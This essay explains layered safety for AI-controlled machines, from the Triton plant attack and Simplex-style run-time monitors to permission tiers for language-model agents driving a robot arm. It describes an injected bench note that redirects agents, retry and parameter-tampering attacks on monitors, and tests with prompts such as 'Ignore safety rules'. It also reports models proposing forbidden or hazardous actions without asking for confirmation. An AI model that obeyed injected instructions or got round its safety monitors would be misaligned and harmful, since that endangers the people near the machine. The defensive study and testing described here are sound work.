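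## Keeping a separate safety system: a plant attack and aircraft practice

A carmaker that retrains its driving model every two weeks may replace each version before it finishes testing that version, and the maker of an AI-driven robot has the same problem. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by treating the complicated controller as untrusted and adding a second, much simpler system that can override it. They then need strong evidence of safety only for the simple system, which rarely changes.

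Chemical plants have long used a simple, separate safety system, and the US Air Force has had a version in its F-16 fighters since 2014. This protection fails if someone can tamper with the safety system. In 2017, intruders took over the safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

### The attack on a plant's safety controllers

At such a plant, one set of controllers runs the process. Another set, the safety instrumented system, monitors values such as pressure and temperature and shuts the process down if these become dangerous. Giles (2019), in MIT Technology Review, describes the safety controllers as the last line of defense against life-threatening disasters. According to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, they are supposed to run independently of the plant's other equipment.

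In June and August 2017, the intruders used malware now known as Triton against the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a notice to companies, holds a Russian government research institute responsible. It says the malware gave the intruders complete remote control of the safety system, so they could have kept it from shutting the plant down in an emergency.

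Disabling the safety controllers would not have caused an explosion by itself. The process would also have had to go wrong, through a fault or interference by the intruders. Triton therefore fits the reasoning in the draft of EN 50742 that an attack on a protective measure exposes people to a hazard that already exists.

The plant shut itself down before anything worse happened. The FBI explains that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, which several of the safety controllers detected. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the research organization MITRE, reports that the shutdown began when the controllers' code failed a check. The two accounts are compatible, since a bug could make altered code fail such a check. The check worked against flawed malware, but it might not have stopped a more careful attack.

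The people who supported the safety system did not at first recognize the failures as an attack. According to Jeffries and colleagues, the plant called in security specialists only after the failures recurred. Looking for a broken part was reasonable, because broken parts stop plants far more often than intruders do. But a botched intrusion can look like an unexplained stop, and a robot's operator who just presses "restart" could miss an attack in the same way.

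The intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. After the August shutdown, they got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

### Who may alter a safety system

The safety controllers had a physical key switch on the front panel. Engineers turn it to "program" to load new software and should turn it back afterward. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a report by the security company Dragos, which found that the switch was in the "program" position during the attack. The plant had also connected the safety system to its operations network, against recommended practice.

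A physical key is a good form of access control because nobody can turn it remotely. If someone had turned the key back and removed it, the intruders would probably have needed a person inside the building to install the malware. The published accounts don't explain why the key was left in place. It may have been for convenience, to save an engineer a trip before the next change. The removable key on an industrial robot's mode selector also depends on people turning it back and taking it out.

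The FBI recommends that operators' screens show an alarm whenever the switch is in the "program" position. This is probably its most useful recommendation, because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory. The FBI also wants plants to audit their keys, lock the controllers in cabinets, and keep the computers that program them off every other network. If other programs need data from the safety system, a one-way gateway can send it out without letting anything back in.

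On a robot, permission to run the machine should not include permission to change its safety functions. The AI model, the operator's account and the manufacturer's cloud service may all need to request movements, but none of them needs permission to raise the speed limit near people. A change that weakens a safety function could require someone to turn a key or hold down a button on the robot itself.

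That rule makes repairs slower. In June 2018, Schneider Electric released a new version of the controller that fixed the flaw Triton had exploited, but in March 2022 the FBI warned that vulnerable older versions were still in use. As a compromise, a robot manufacturer could send the update over the network and have the robot install it only after someone nearby confirms it. It also helps to keep the safety software so small that it seldom needs an update.

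Some protection needs no software. Jeffries and colleagues recommend pressure relief valves, barriers that contain spills, and safety logic built from relays, which is harder to attack than a programmable controller. A robot's equivalents might be weak motors, a brake that closes when the power fails, and a metal stop that limits how far a joint can turn.

### Monitor, switch and fallback

A plant's safety system usually just shuts the plant down, but a moving machine may need one that can take over the controls. In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor can switch control from an unverified controller to a safe fallback during operation. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s.

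*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting problem. One sorting program is fast but too complicated to verify, and another is slow but proven correct. The computer lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items. It then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program is badly written or comes from an untrusted source.

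Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command, which is easier to determine. If the controller couldn't, Simplex rejects the command. Otherwise, it allows the command without checking whether it is the right one.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight control software is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses older, simpler control laws from the Boeing 747. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions the older laws can handle.

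The fallback can be much less capable than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (title shortened), a 2026 research agenda on learned controllers, treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex.

The warehouse arm's fallback, for instance, would only have to lower the crate and stop, without reading any labels. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes some newer designs that calculate during operation which states the machine could reach next, and switch to the fallback if any of them is unsafe.

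ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), turns the idea into requirements, mainly for drones. The table compares its main parts across three machines.

| Part | Chemical plant | F-16 | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Process controllers and their operators | The pilot | A learned model |
| Monitor | Compares pressure and temperature with limits | Compares the predicted path with a map of the terrain | Compares the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance |
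| Switching rule | A value passes its limit | A pull-up will soon be too late | The obstacle is about to be too close |
| Fallback | Shut the process down | Level the wings and pull up | Brake |

Under F3269, the switch accepts instructions only from the monitor, so the untrusted controller cannot keep itself in control. The fallback must be ready the moment the monitor selects it and may use only data that has passed checks. Designers must also determine the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and the fallback can handle it, and restrict the aircraft to those conditions.

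The standard warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, add in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and fallback need the same level of assurance that the untrusted function would have needed. Designers still have to do this demanding assurance work, but on a much smaller piece of software.

Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part. Triton shows that the simple part also needs protection from attackers. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) had already adapted Simplex to security after the discovery of Stuxnet, malware that reportedly damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program.

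### A robot that has to brake

Suppose a learned model steers a delivery robot down a hospital corridor at 2 meters per second. The fallback is a small program that only brakes, slowing the robot by 1 meter per second every second. The sensors, monitor, switch and brakes together take 0.2 seconds to react.

During the reaction time, t, the robot travels v × t at its original speed, v. Braking at a constant rate, a, then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/2a. The total stopping distance is:

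d = v × t + v²/2a = 2 × 0.2 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 meters

The monitor must therefore act while the obstacle is still at least 2.4 meters away. At 2.3 meters, the robot has not touched anything, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. A monitor that waited for the car to hit the wall would act too late to prevent the crash.

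| Speed (m/s) | Reaction distance (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so slowing down early makes it much shorter. The monitor could cap the speed according to the clear space ahead instead of waiting until it has to brake hard. With one meter clear, the cap would be about 1.2 meters per second.

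The formula holds only if the obstacle stands still. A person walking toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second would cover another 3.5 meters in the 2.2 seconds the robot takes to stop, so separation distances for industrial robots include a person's approach speed.

It also assumes that the brakes perform as expected, so the 2.4 meters is a minimum. If a wet floor reduces braking to 0.8 meters per second squared, the distance rises to 2.9 meters. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, warns that a physical failure can change how a machine moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tested a Simplex design in simulation and on a real wheeled robot. The simulations confirmed the theory, but the real robot needed extra safety margins because its movement differed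 from the model.

An intruder could defeat the monitor without changing its program. If someone changed the stored braking rate from 1 to 2 meters per second squared, the monitor would calculate a stopping distance of 1.4 meters and act one meter too late. The robot would hit the obstacle at about 1.4 meters per second. Like the payload setting on an industrial arm, the braking rate needs as much protection as the software that uses it.

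### The fighter jet that pulls up by itself

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

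Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the jet would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control. F3269 includes a ground collision system as an example and classifies the pilot as the "unassured function". Even a licensed pilot can faint or become disoriented. The monitor works the same way whether the untrusted controller is a person or a neural network.

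The number of rescues depends on the date of the count. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Another AFRL count gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* has the highest figure, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organizations helped develop the system and have an interest in its reputation, but each save refers to a particular aircraft that landed. The laboratory's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes is a projection and is harder to check. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to its article *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

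The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers used the results to set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Hospital staff might turn off the safety system on a robot that keeps braking for shadows, for much the same reasons that an engineer leaves a key in the "program" position.

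An F-16 pilot can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery or switch the system off, even though the design treats the pilot as the untrusted part. A robot's AI model should not be able to override its safety monitor. If anyone can, it should be a person who can see the robot and its surroundings.

Auto GCAS also stops intervening if equipment it depends on has failed, because a faulty reading could make it fly the jet into the ground. The Saudi plant's safety system instead shut the process down when it detected a problem. Both responses make sense because a plant can usually stop, while an aircraft has to keep flying and its pilot is probably awake to fly it. A parked robot arm is like the plant in this respect. A humanoid in mid-step is closer to the jet, but it may have no human operator to take over.

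The ground is also an unusually easy hazard to monitor. It doesn't move, the Air Force has maps of it, and the same maneuver almost always avoids it. A robot in a shop can't use a stored map to locate children, because they move around.

### Changing the model without repeating the safety case

Run-time assurance could solve much of the problem with retrained models. F3269 is meant to let manufacturers upgrade the untrusted function after certification with little change to the approval. If the monitor would stop the delivery robot in time whatever the model did, a new model would not need 3 million crash-free miles before its release, at least where collisions are concerned.

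Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this argument holds. The model must have no other route to the motors, and the monitor, its estimate of the surroundings and the fallback must stay the same. The monitor also must not relax its checks when the model reports high confidence, because a faulty or malicious model could do so every time.

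A less obvious problem arises when a model can try again after a rejection. Suppose a statistical check wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous actions, and the model proposes one dangerous action after another until the check accepts one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through after k attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>k</sup>

That comes to 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. This can happen without a malicious model, since many AI planners routinely generate several options. Wan and colleagues recommend that the monitor work out the set of safe actions in advance and accept only those. The robot could then calculate its maximum safe speed once, and retries would not change it.

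No monitor can make up for missing information, however. Suppose the robot's sensors cannot distinguish an open doorway from a clean glass door. If the monitor lets the robot through 95% of open doorways, it will also let it drive into 95% of the glass doors. Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance of allowing a dangerous action, β is the chance of blocking a safe one, and δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For the glass door, δ is 0, so α and β cannot both be small. The hospital could put stickers on the glass, add a sensor that detects glass, or have the robot approach every doorway slowly enough to stop on contact.

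### What a signature on a model shows

A monitor limits the damage a bad model can do, but a manufacturer still wants to know that the robot is running the correct model. In model signing, the developer adds a digital signature to the model file, as it would to an update, and the robot checks the signature before loading the model. If an intruder has changed even one of the model's billions of weights, the check fails.

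This is worth doing, and it would close the gap in the draft of EN 50742, under which a manufacturer might protect the speed limit but not the model file. But a signature shows only that the file is the one the developer released, not that the model behaves safely.

A signature can be better evidence of safety for conventional software, because engineers may have reviewed the code line by line before signing it. Nobody can review a large model's weights that way. If something went wrong during training, the developer may sign the model without knowing it is faulty. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a finding that tampered training data can give a robot dangerous behavior that survives security checks.

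A robot that checks the signature only at startup may also miss a change that an intruder makes in memory later.

A manufacturer could sign the model together with a record of its training data, the tests it passed, and the robot and safety limits it was tested with. A robot could then reject a model that nobody had tested on its type of arm. This would prevent accidental mix-ups, and the record would make it easier to find every affected robot after a recall. The record would only cover past tests, though, and a robot may encounter something in a new kitchen that those tests did not include.

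To ensure the integrity of a learned controller, the manufacturer therefore has to know where the training data came from and which tests apply to this version, as well as keeping the file intact. It also has to protect the monitor separately, in case the model is faulty despite these checks.

### Harmful tasks done smoothly

The most serious objection to run-time assurance is that the monitor may not measure what makes an action dangerous. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The movement is the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a monitor that checks speed, force and distance could allow both. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point more generally: "a stable controller may faithfully execute an unsafe objective".

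Auto GCAS has this limit too. It keeps the jet from hitting the ground but would not stop a pilot from bombing the wrong building.

Barez still wants simple safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. A zone around the child would help in the kettle example too, if it kept out the kettle as well as the arm. But it would also stop the robot from doing some useful jobs, such as handing someone a cup of tea.

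Engineers can also use a simple monitor to detect some harmful tasks from physical measurements. A temperature sensor in the gripper could detect a hot load, and the controller could then let the gripper tilt only over a marked tray. The monitor would not need to recognize a kettle or a child. This works for hazards someone has anticipated, so it suits a robot with a few fixed jobs better than a general household helper.

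Other researchers want to check the task as well as the movement. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that existing work focuses on matters such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It adds checks on whether a high-level command would take the vehicle into a restricted area or leave it unable to finish its route. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) goes further, with explicit policies on what an AI agent may do with a robot, a monitor that can intervene, and records for a later audit. Checking an agent's commands can catch a forbidden task before the robot moves, if the policy covers that task and the command describes it accurately.

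A second AI model used as the monitor could recognize the child and the kettle, and would probably catch some mistakes that a distance sensor would miss. But nobody could verify it in the way Simplex requires, and if it had learned from data similar to the first model's, it might misread the same scene in the same way. A manufacturer could reasonably let it veto a movement that the simple monitor had approved, but not approve one that the simple monitor had blocked.

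## A robot arm run by language-model agents

Run-time monitors check a movement regardless of who requested it, while ordinary access control mainly checks the requester. In *When Agents Control Robots*, Ranathunga, Fernando and Rea (2026) try to combine the two. Their policy model extends zero trust to physical motion, so that permission depends on what a command could do to the people and objects near the robot.

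Cobot-Claw is a working system that controls a real UR3e, a small robot arm made by Universal Robots. An operator types a request in ordinary language, and an orchestrator agent passes the work to three specialist agents: a robotic agent that moves the arm and gripper, a vision agent that interprets data from a 3D camera, and a configuration agent. All four agents run on large language or vision models. They reach the hardware through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to software tools.

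### Why permission to call a tool is too coarse

In Cobot-Claw, an agent moves the arm and gripper by calling tools. As with "place" on the warehouse arm, permission to call a tool covers both its safe and its dangerous uses. The same 90-degree turn of a joint is harmless in an empty room but can hit someone standing at the bench. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) makes the general point that "a program can stay within its software permissions while commanding unsafe motion".

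A fixed speed cap solves only part of this. A cap low enough to be safe beside a person makes the arm needlessly slow overnight in a locked room, while a cap that suits the locked room is too high once people arrive in the morning. The permission has to change with the surroundings, perhaps several times a minute.

Ranathunga and colleagues point out that existing policy languages, such as Amazon's Cedar, cover digital resources and define no rules for physical actuation. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because an engineer could add "person within one meter" to the information in a request. But these languages have no scale for deciding how much that information should matter.

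### Five tiers of physical impact

Ranathunga and colleagues propose a scale of five Physical Impact Tiers. The examples in the last column are illustrative, though the middle three follow conditions in their experiment.

| Tier | Possible consequence | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None outside the computer | Allow and log | Read the joint angles |
| 1 | Fully reversible | Allow and log | Move the arm in an empty workspace |
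| 2 | Reversible with effort; minor risk | Allow if the agent's trust score is high enough; otherwise ask a person | Pass over a fragile object |
| 3 | Equipment damage or minor harm | Ask a person; refuse if no answer comes in time | Move with someone half a meter from the base |
| 4 | Serious injury or damage to infrastructure | Refuse unless two people have approved it beforehand | Swing a blade beside someone |

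Each tool has a basic rating. Before a command runs, the system also rates its parameters, such as speed, and the current surroundings. The command's tier is the highest of the three:

tier = max(tool, parameters, surroundings)

Suppose the operator asks for a sweeping arc from left to right, and the robotic agent turns this into joint movements at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second. The ratings for the tool and the speed are again illustrative.

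| Situation | Tool | Parameters | Surroundings | Tier | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty workspace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Allow and log |
| Glass object under the arm's path | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Depends on the trust score |
| Person half a meter from the base | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Ask a person |

In the last row, the system holds the command before it reaches the arm's controller and sends it to the person the agents are working for. If that person approves, the arm moves. Someone else may be standing next to the arm, and they have no say in the decision.

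Taking the highest rating prevents low ratings from offsetting a high one. The average of 1, 1 and 3 is about 1.7, which might have let the arm move without approval. But the highest rating doesn't reflect how risks combine. If a fast sweep over glass rates 2 for speed and 2 for surroundings, the command stays at tier 2, although the combination is riskier than either factor alone.

If the surroundings are rated 3 because a person is nearby, the command needs approval even if the arm slows from 0.2 radians per second to 0.02. An arm beside a packing table would need approvals all day. ISO 10218 has other methods for arms that work near people. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* lists speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm slows or stops as someone approaches, and power and force limiting, which limits how hard it can press on someone. Neither method requires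 a person to approve each movement. A practical version of the tiers would lower the surroundings rating when either method is active.

### Authority that can only shrink

When one agent gives work to another, it also has to pass on some authority. Ranathunga and colleagues require every chain of delegation to begin with a person, and each link can only narrow what the previous one allowed.

Suppose the operator lets the orchestrator move the arm over the left half of the bench at up to 0.3 radians per second. The orchestrator lets the robotic agent move the arm over the same area at up to 0.2 radians per second, and gives the vision agent access only to the camera. Someone then leaves a printed note on the bench telling the robot to move at 1 radian per second. The vision agent reads the note and repeats it to the orchestrator, which treats it as a genuine instruction and passes it to the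 robotic agent. When the robotic agent requests that speed, the system checks the request against the chain of permissions, finds the limit of 0.2 and refuses.

Without such a rule, an attacker only needs to fool the agent easiest to reach. Ranathunga and colleagues call this amplification, meaning that the harm depends on the most powerful agent the instruction eventually reaches, not the one that first received it. The tokens in NIST's project on agent identity could carry the same limits if they specified an area and a speed as well as a task.

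Limiting an agent's authority doesn't protect against false information. If the vision agent wrongly reports that the left half of the bench is clear, the robotic agent can move into someone's hand at 0.2 radians per second without exceeding its authority. So the policy model also checks where sensor data came from before anyone can use it to authorize a movement. That check would catch a forged camera feed, but not a genuine image that the vision agent has misinterpreted.

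The trust scores that decide tier 2 have a similar weakness. An agent with a spotless record can still misread the next scene, and its good score would then let a tier 2 command through without a human check. The scores depend on an agent's past interactions and any warning signs, and they fade with time. They are a reasonable way to catch gradual drift, since an agent that keeps moving close to the edge of its zone would lose trust, and the system would reduce its authority to a safe minimum until a person restored it.

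### Moves that are harmless one at a time

Suppose a rule limits each step to 0.1 radians. If the gripper is half a meter from the base, a step of that size moves it 5 centimeters. Ten such steps in the same direction each obey the rule, but together they move the gripper about half a meter, perhaps from the middle of the bench to where someone is working. Ranathunga and colleagues therefore include a check on the combined sequence before it runs.

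It is more practical to track where the commands have left the arm and what it is holding, and apply rules to that, than to list every forbidden sequence of commands. With 20 possible commands, there are 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, sequences of five. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several tools that take a similar approach. Safety Chip and RoboGuard check a robot's actions or plans against rules about order and timing, such as a rule against opening the gripper until the load is on the table. RoboSafe also checks the robot's recent actions.

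*RoboSafe* (2025) includes two demonstrations on a small physical arm controlled by the language model GPT-4o. In one, the arm was supposed to pick up a knife and swing it wildly. In the other, it was supposed to lift a wooden cube and throw it down from a height. Both times, the guard stopped the arm after it had picked up the object. A guard that checked each command separately might have had to ban picking up knives altogether, which would make the arm useless for many kitchen jobs. The demonstrations show that the method can work on hardware, but two are too few to estimate how often it does.

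The system should keep one record of the robot's past moves, rather than a separate record for each agent. Otherwise an attacker could split a ten-step movement between two agents, and neither agent's record would contain the whole movement.

### Sixty runs on a real arm

These safeguards would be less necessary if a good model slowed down near people without being told to. Ranathunga and colleagues tested this on the UR3e with Gemma 4, which ran on local hardware, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they accessed over the internet. They asked for a sweeping arc made of small joint movements and did not mention speed. In one condition, the prompt included only this request. In the second, it added that a fragile glass object was on the table below the arm's path, and in the third, that a human operator was standing half a meter from the base. Each model did ten runs in each condition, for a total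 of 60.

They recorded the average joint speed in each run. To convert it to the speed of the arm's tip, multiply it by the distance from the joint:

v = ω × r = 0.5 rad/s × 0.5 m = 0.25 m/s

The half meter is the arm's maximum reach, according to Universal Robots' *UR3e Technische Spezifikationen* (2025).

| Model | Surroundings in the prompt | Mean joint speed (rad/s) | Tip speed at full reach (m/s) |
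|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Empty | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 | Fragile object | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 | Person near | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Empty | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fragile object | 0.17 | 0.085 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Person near | 0.21 | 0.105 |

Gemma 4's speed did not respond to the surroundings and barely varied from run to run, so 0.5 looks like a default. Claude Sonnet 4.6 slowed down a lot in both riskier conditions, but with a person nearby its speed ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 in response to identical prompts. Ranathunga and colleagues conclude that neither model provides an enforceable guarantee. They add that an attacker could exploit the variation by repeating a command until the model set a dangerous speed.

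They also criticize Claude Sonnet 4.6 for moving faster near a person than over glass, since a person belongs to the higher tier, but this criticism is weaker. The standard deviation of the speeds with a person nearby was 0.047. If the speeds over glass varied as much, a gap of 0.04 between two sets of ten runs would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The order also isn't absurd, because the glass was directly under the path, while the person stood at the edge of the arm's reach.

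### Comparison with the reduced-speed limit

Gemma 4's speed of 0.25 meters per second equals the reduced-speed limit in ISO 10218, which IBF Solutions lists among the mandatory safety functions in the standard's second part. Neither model's average speed exceeded that limit in any condition. The experiment shows that Gemma 4 does not adapt to people, but not that the arm moved dangerously fast.

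Gemma 4's speed may still have been unsafe. The reduced-speed mode is meant for a trained technician holding an enabling switch. In Cobot-Claw, the agents chose the movement, and the person beside the arm might not have expected it. The calculation also leaves out the gripper. If the gripper extends 15 centimeters beyond the arm's reach, its end moves at 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325 meters per second, which is over the limit. Speeds can also add up when several joints turn in the same direction.

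The larger difference is in reliability. IBF Solutions gives performance level d as the default requirement for the reduced-speed function, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 0.30 radians per second, or 0.15 meters per second at the tip, in about ten runs with a person nearby. By the same reasoning as for crash-free miles, ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Replacing a speed limit in the safety controller with a model would require far more evidence, even if the model always slowed down in tests. The arm's top speed gives no protection, since Universal Robots lists it as 1 meter per second.

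The 60 runs tested the models without the policy layer, which Ranathunga and colleagues had not yet built. They assessed the layer's design by matching its 25 kinds of rule to five kinds of attack: misleading the camera, passing malicious instructions between agents, poisoning an agent's memory or reference documents, gaining extra tool permissions, and combining allowed moves. They found at least one rule to detect, prevent and contain each attack. This is a useful check for gaps in the design, but it doesn't test whether the rules would act quickly enough or measure how often they would interrupt ordinary work. They plan to build the layer next and have testers attack it.

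### Who rates the surroundings?

The tier is reliable only if the information used to set it is accurate. In the experiment, the models learned about the person and the glass from a sentence. In ordinary use, sensors or the vision agent would have to detect them. If the person went undetected, the surroundings would be rated 1 and the arm would move without human approval.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, gave three OpenAI models control of a simulated arm and made requests that sounded harmless but were hazardous in the scene. One request was to switch on a power supply, which was hazardous because a soldering iron was lying on the wooden desk. Between 71% and 100% of these tasks ended in an unsafe state, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. No model refused or asked for confirmation. Tasks ended safely only when the model tried and failed to complete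 them, so the lower rates don't reflect greater caution.

In two trials on a real arm, the agent rubbed a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue and poured water over another, although both times the wrist camera clearly showed the module before the agent acted. Sun and Zhang ran each trial only once, so the trials don't show how often this happens. But they illustrate a failure that better cameras would not fix, because the hazard is already visible and the model does not treat it as one.

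A vision agent that only looks for hazards might spot them better than one that is also doing a task. For detecting people, a laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive mat is a safer choice because it doesn't need to interpret the scene. The system should also rate the surroundings at 3 or 4 when a sensor fails or two sensors disagree. These measures would work for detecting a person, but much less well for recognizing that a pot is empty or that a circuit board must stay dry.

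### Limits enforced outside the model

Other researchers have built simpler versions of the check just before the motors. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) put a layer between the language model and the robot to block any direct movement command above a speed limit and any function not on an approved list. They ran it on a wheeled robot, a Unitree Go2 robot dog and a Unitree G1 humanoid.

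To measure how often the layer had to block an action, the researchers gave four models prompts such as "Ignore safety rules" and "Go as fast as you can". On the wheeled robot, each model received 100 such prompts. GPT-5.2 proposed at least one forbidden action in response to 9% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 to 14%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 31% and Llama 4 Maverick to 43%. The layer blocked all of these actions. The percentages would presumably be much lower in ordinary use, because these prompts were deliberately provocative. The differences still matter to an owner who plans to change models, because the new model may propose forbidden actions several times as often as the old one.

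Telling the model the limits also helped. When Cardenas and colleagues removed the numerical limits from what GPT-5.2 could read, its rate of forbidden proposals rose from 9% to 12%. The same change raised the rate in a rival system from 14% to 22%. This suggests that Gemma 4 might have slowed down if its prompt had included a speed limit for working near people. Stating the limits in the prompt is an easy improvement, but the layer is still necessary because some forbidden proposals remained.

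Tests with simulated robots gave similar results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes 110 trials in which prompts were designed to make a drone leave its permitted zone. The model declined 48 of the commands, and the server that relayed commands to the drone blocked the other 62. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), eight deliberate faults led a language-model planner to send eight commands that broke the rules, and six of those commands moved a robot. When a coordinate was corrupted, a model without enforced checks tended to guess a plausible location and send a rover there.

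Blocking every forbidden command is relatively easy for Cardenas and colleagues because they forbid only things that software can measure exactly, such as a speed above 1 meter per second. Their layer does not guarantee that the robot avoids collisions, although an optional laser sensor can stop it from driving forward when something is within 35 centimeters. The tiers require harder judgments, which will be wrong more often.

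### Checking a movement after it starts

Ranathunga and colleagues' system calculates the tier before a command runs, but the surroundings can change afterward. At 0.5 radians per second, a half-circle sweep takes about 6.3 seconds. Someone walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 10 meters in that time, so a person outside the room when the sweep began could reach the arm before the sweep ended. Dividing the sweep into short moves gives the system more chances to check.

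*Harnessing Embodied Agents* addresses this with a system that keeps monitoring a movement after allowing it. The system can also change a request instead of accepting or refusing it, for example by reducing the speed in a room shared with people. That would remove the need for many of the human approvals that tier 3 requires.

The tests ran 1,000 trials per method with a simulated arm on a mobile base. Before movements began, the full system blocked 96.2% of unauthorized actions, compared with 59.5% for simple fixed rules. Two other designs that check only before a movement starts did equally well at that stage but missed every violation that arose later. The full system detected 61.3% of those later violations, and unsafe movements continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with all cases under the two other designs. After a failure, the full system recovered 90.7% of the time, compared with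 33.4% for a robot with no oversight.

The simulation detected each violation with a preset probability of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the type of environment, rather than by processing images or sensor readings. These probabilities average 60%, so the 61.3% detection rate is close to what the researchers put in and is less informative than it looks. When they set the probability to 100%, detection rose to 96.4% and no unsafe movement continued, but this part of the test did not count the false alarms that such a sensitive detector would cause on a real robot.

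The system noticed someone coming too close to the arm only 24.8% of the time, its lowest result and the most important one for people nearby. This was mainly because it looked for people only in environments labeled as shared with humans. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* treats this as a calibration problem, but a label can be out of date, and a cleaner may walk into a workshop that the software lists as unoccupied. The system should watch for people by default, and an owner who wants to turn this off should have to show that nobody can get in.

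### Scoring robots on obedience to rules

The same research group has also proposed a benchmark for comparing systems, *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). They argue that most robot tests measure whether a robot finishes its task but not whether it had permission for its actions. The benchmark covers seven subjects: unauthorized actions, changing conditions, recovery from failure, moving to a new setting, software upgrades, human intervention and record-keeping.

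In one example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug it can't see. The mug may be in a cabinet that holds fragile items, and the robot needs a supervisor's approval to open it. A robot that opens the cabinet without approval and one that asks and gets approval 1.2 seconds later both deliver the mug. An ordinary test would give both full marks, but this benchmark gives the first a lower score.

Qin and colleagues ran four types of planner through 125 scenarios in a household simulator. The overall score ranges from 0 to 1. The figures for unauthorized actions come from the 25 scenarios designed to test for such actions.

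| Planner | Overall score | Unauthorized actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries only to finish the task | 0.577 | 34.1% | 89.6% |
| Writes its own control code | 0.636 | 34.1% | 88.0% |
| Prefers actions it is likely to perform well | 0.723 | 4.7% | 89.6% |
| Has a layer that enforces rules | 0.944 | 0% | 69.6% |

The first three planners complete almost the same share of tasks, so a buyer who compared only completion rates would miss a sevenfold difference in unauthorized actions. The third planner had no rules to follow. It mostly avoided restricted actions because they tended to be ones it had not been trained to perform. This protection was largely accidental and could disappear with more training.

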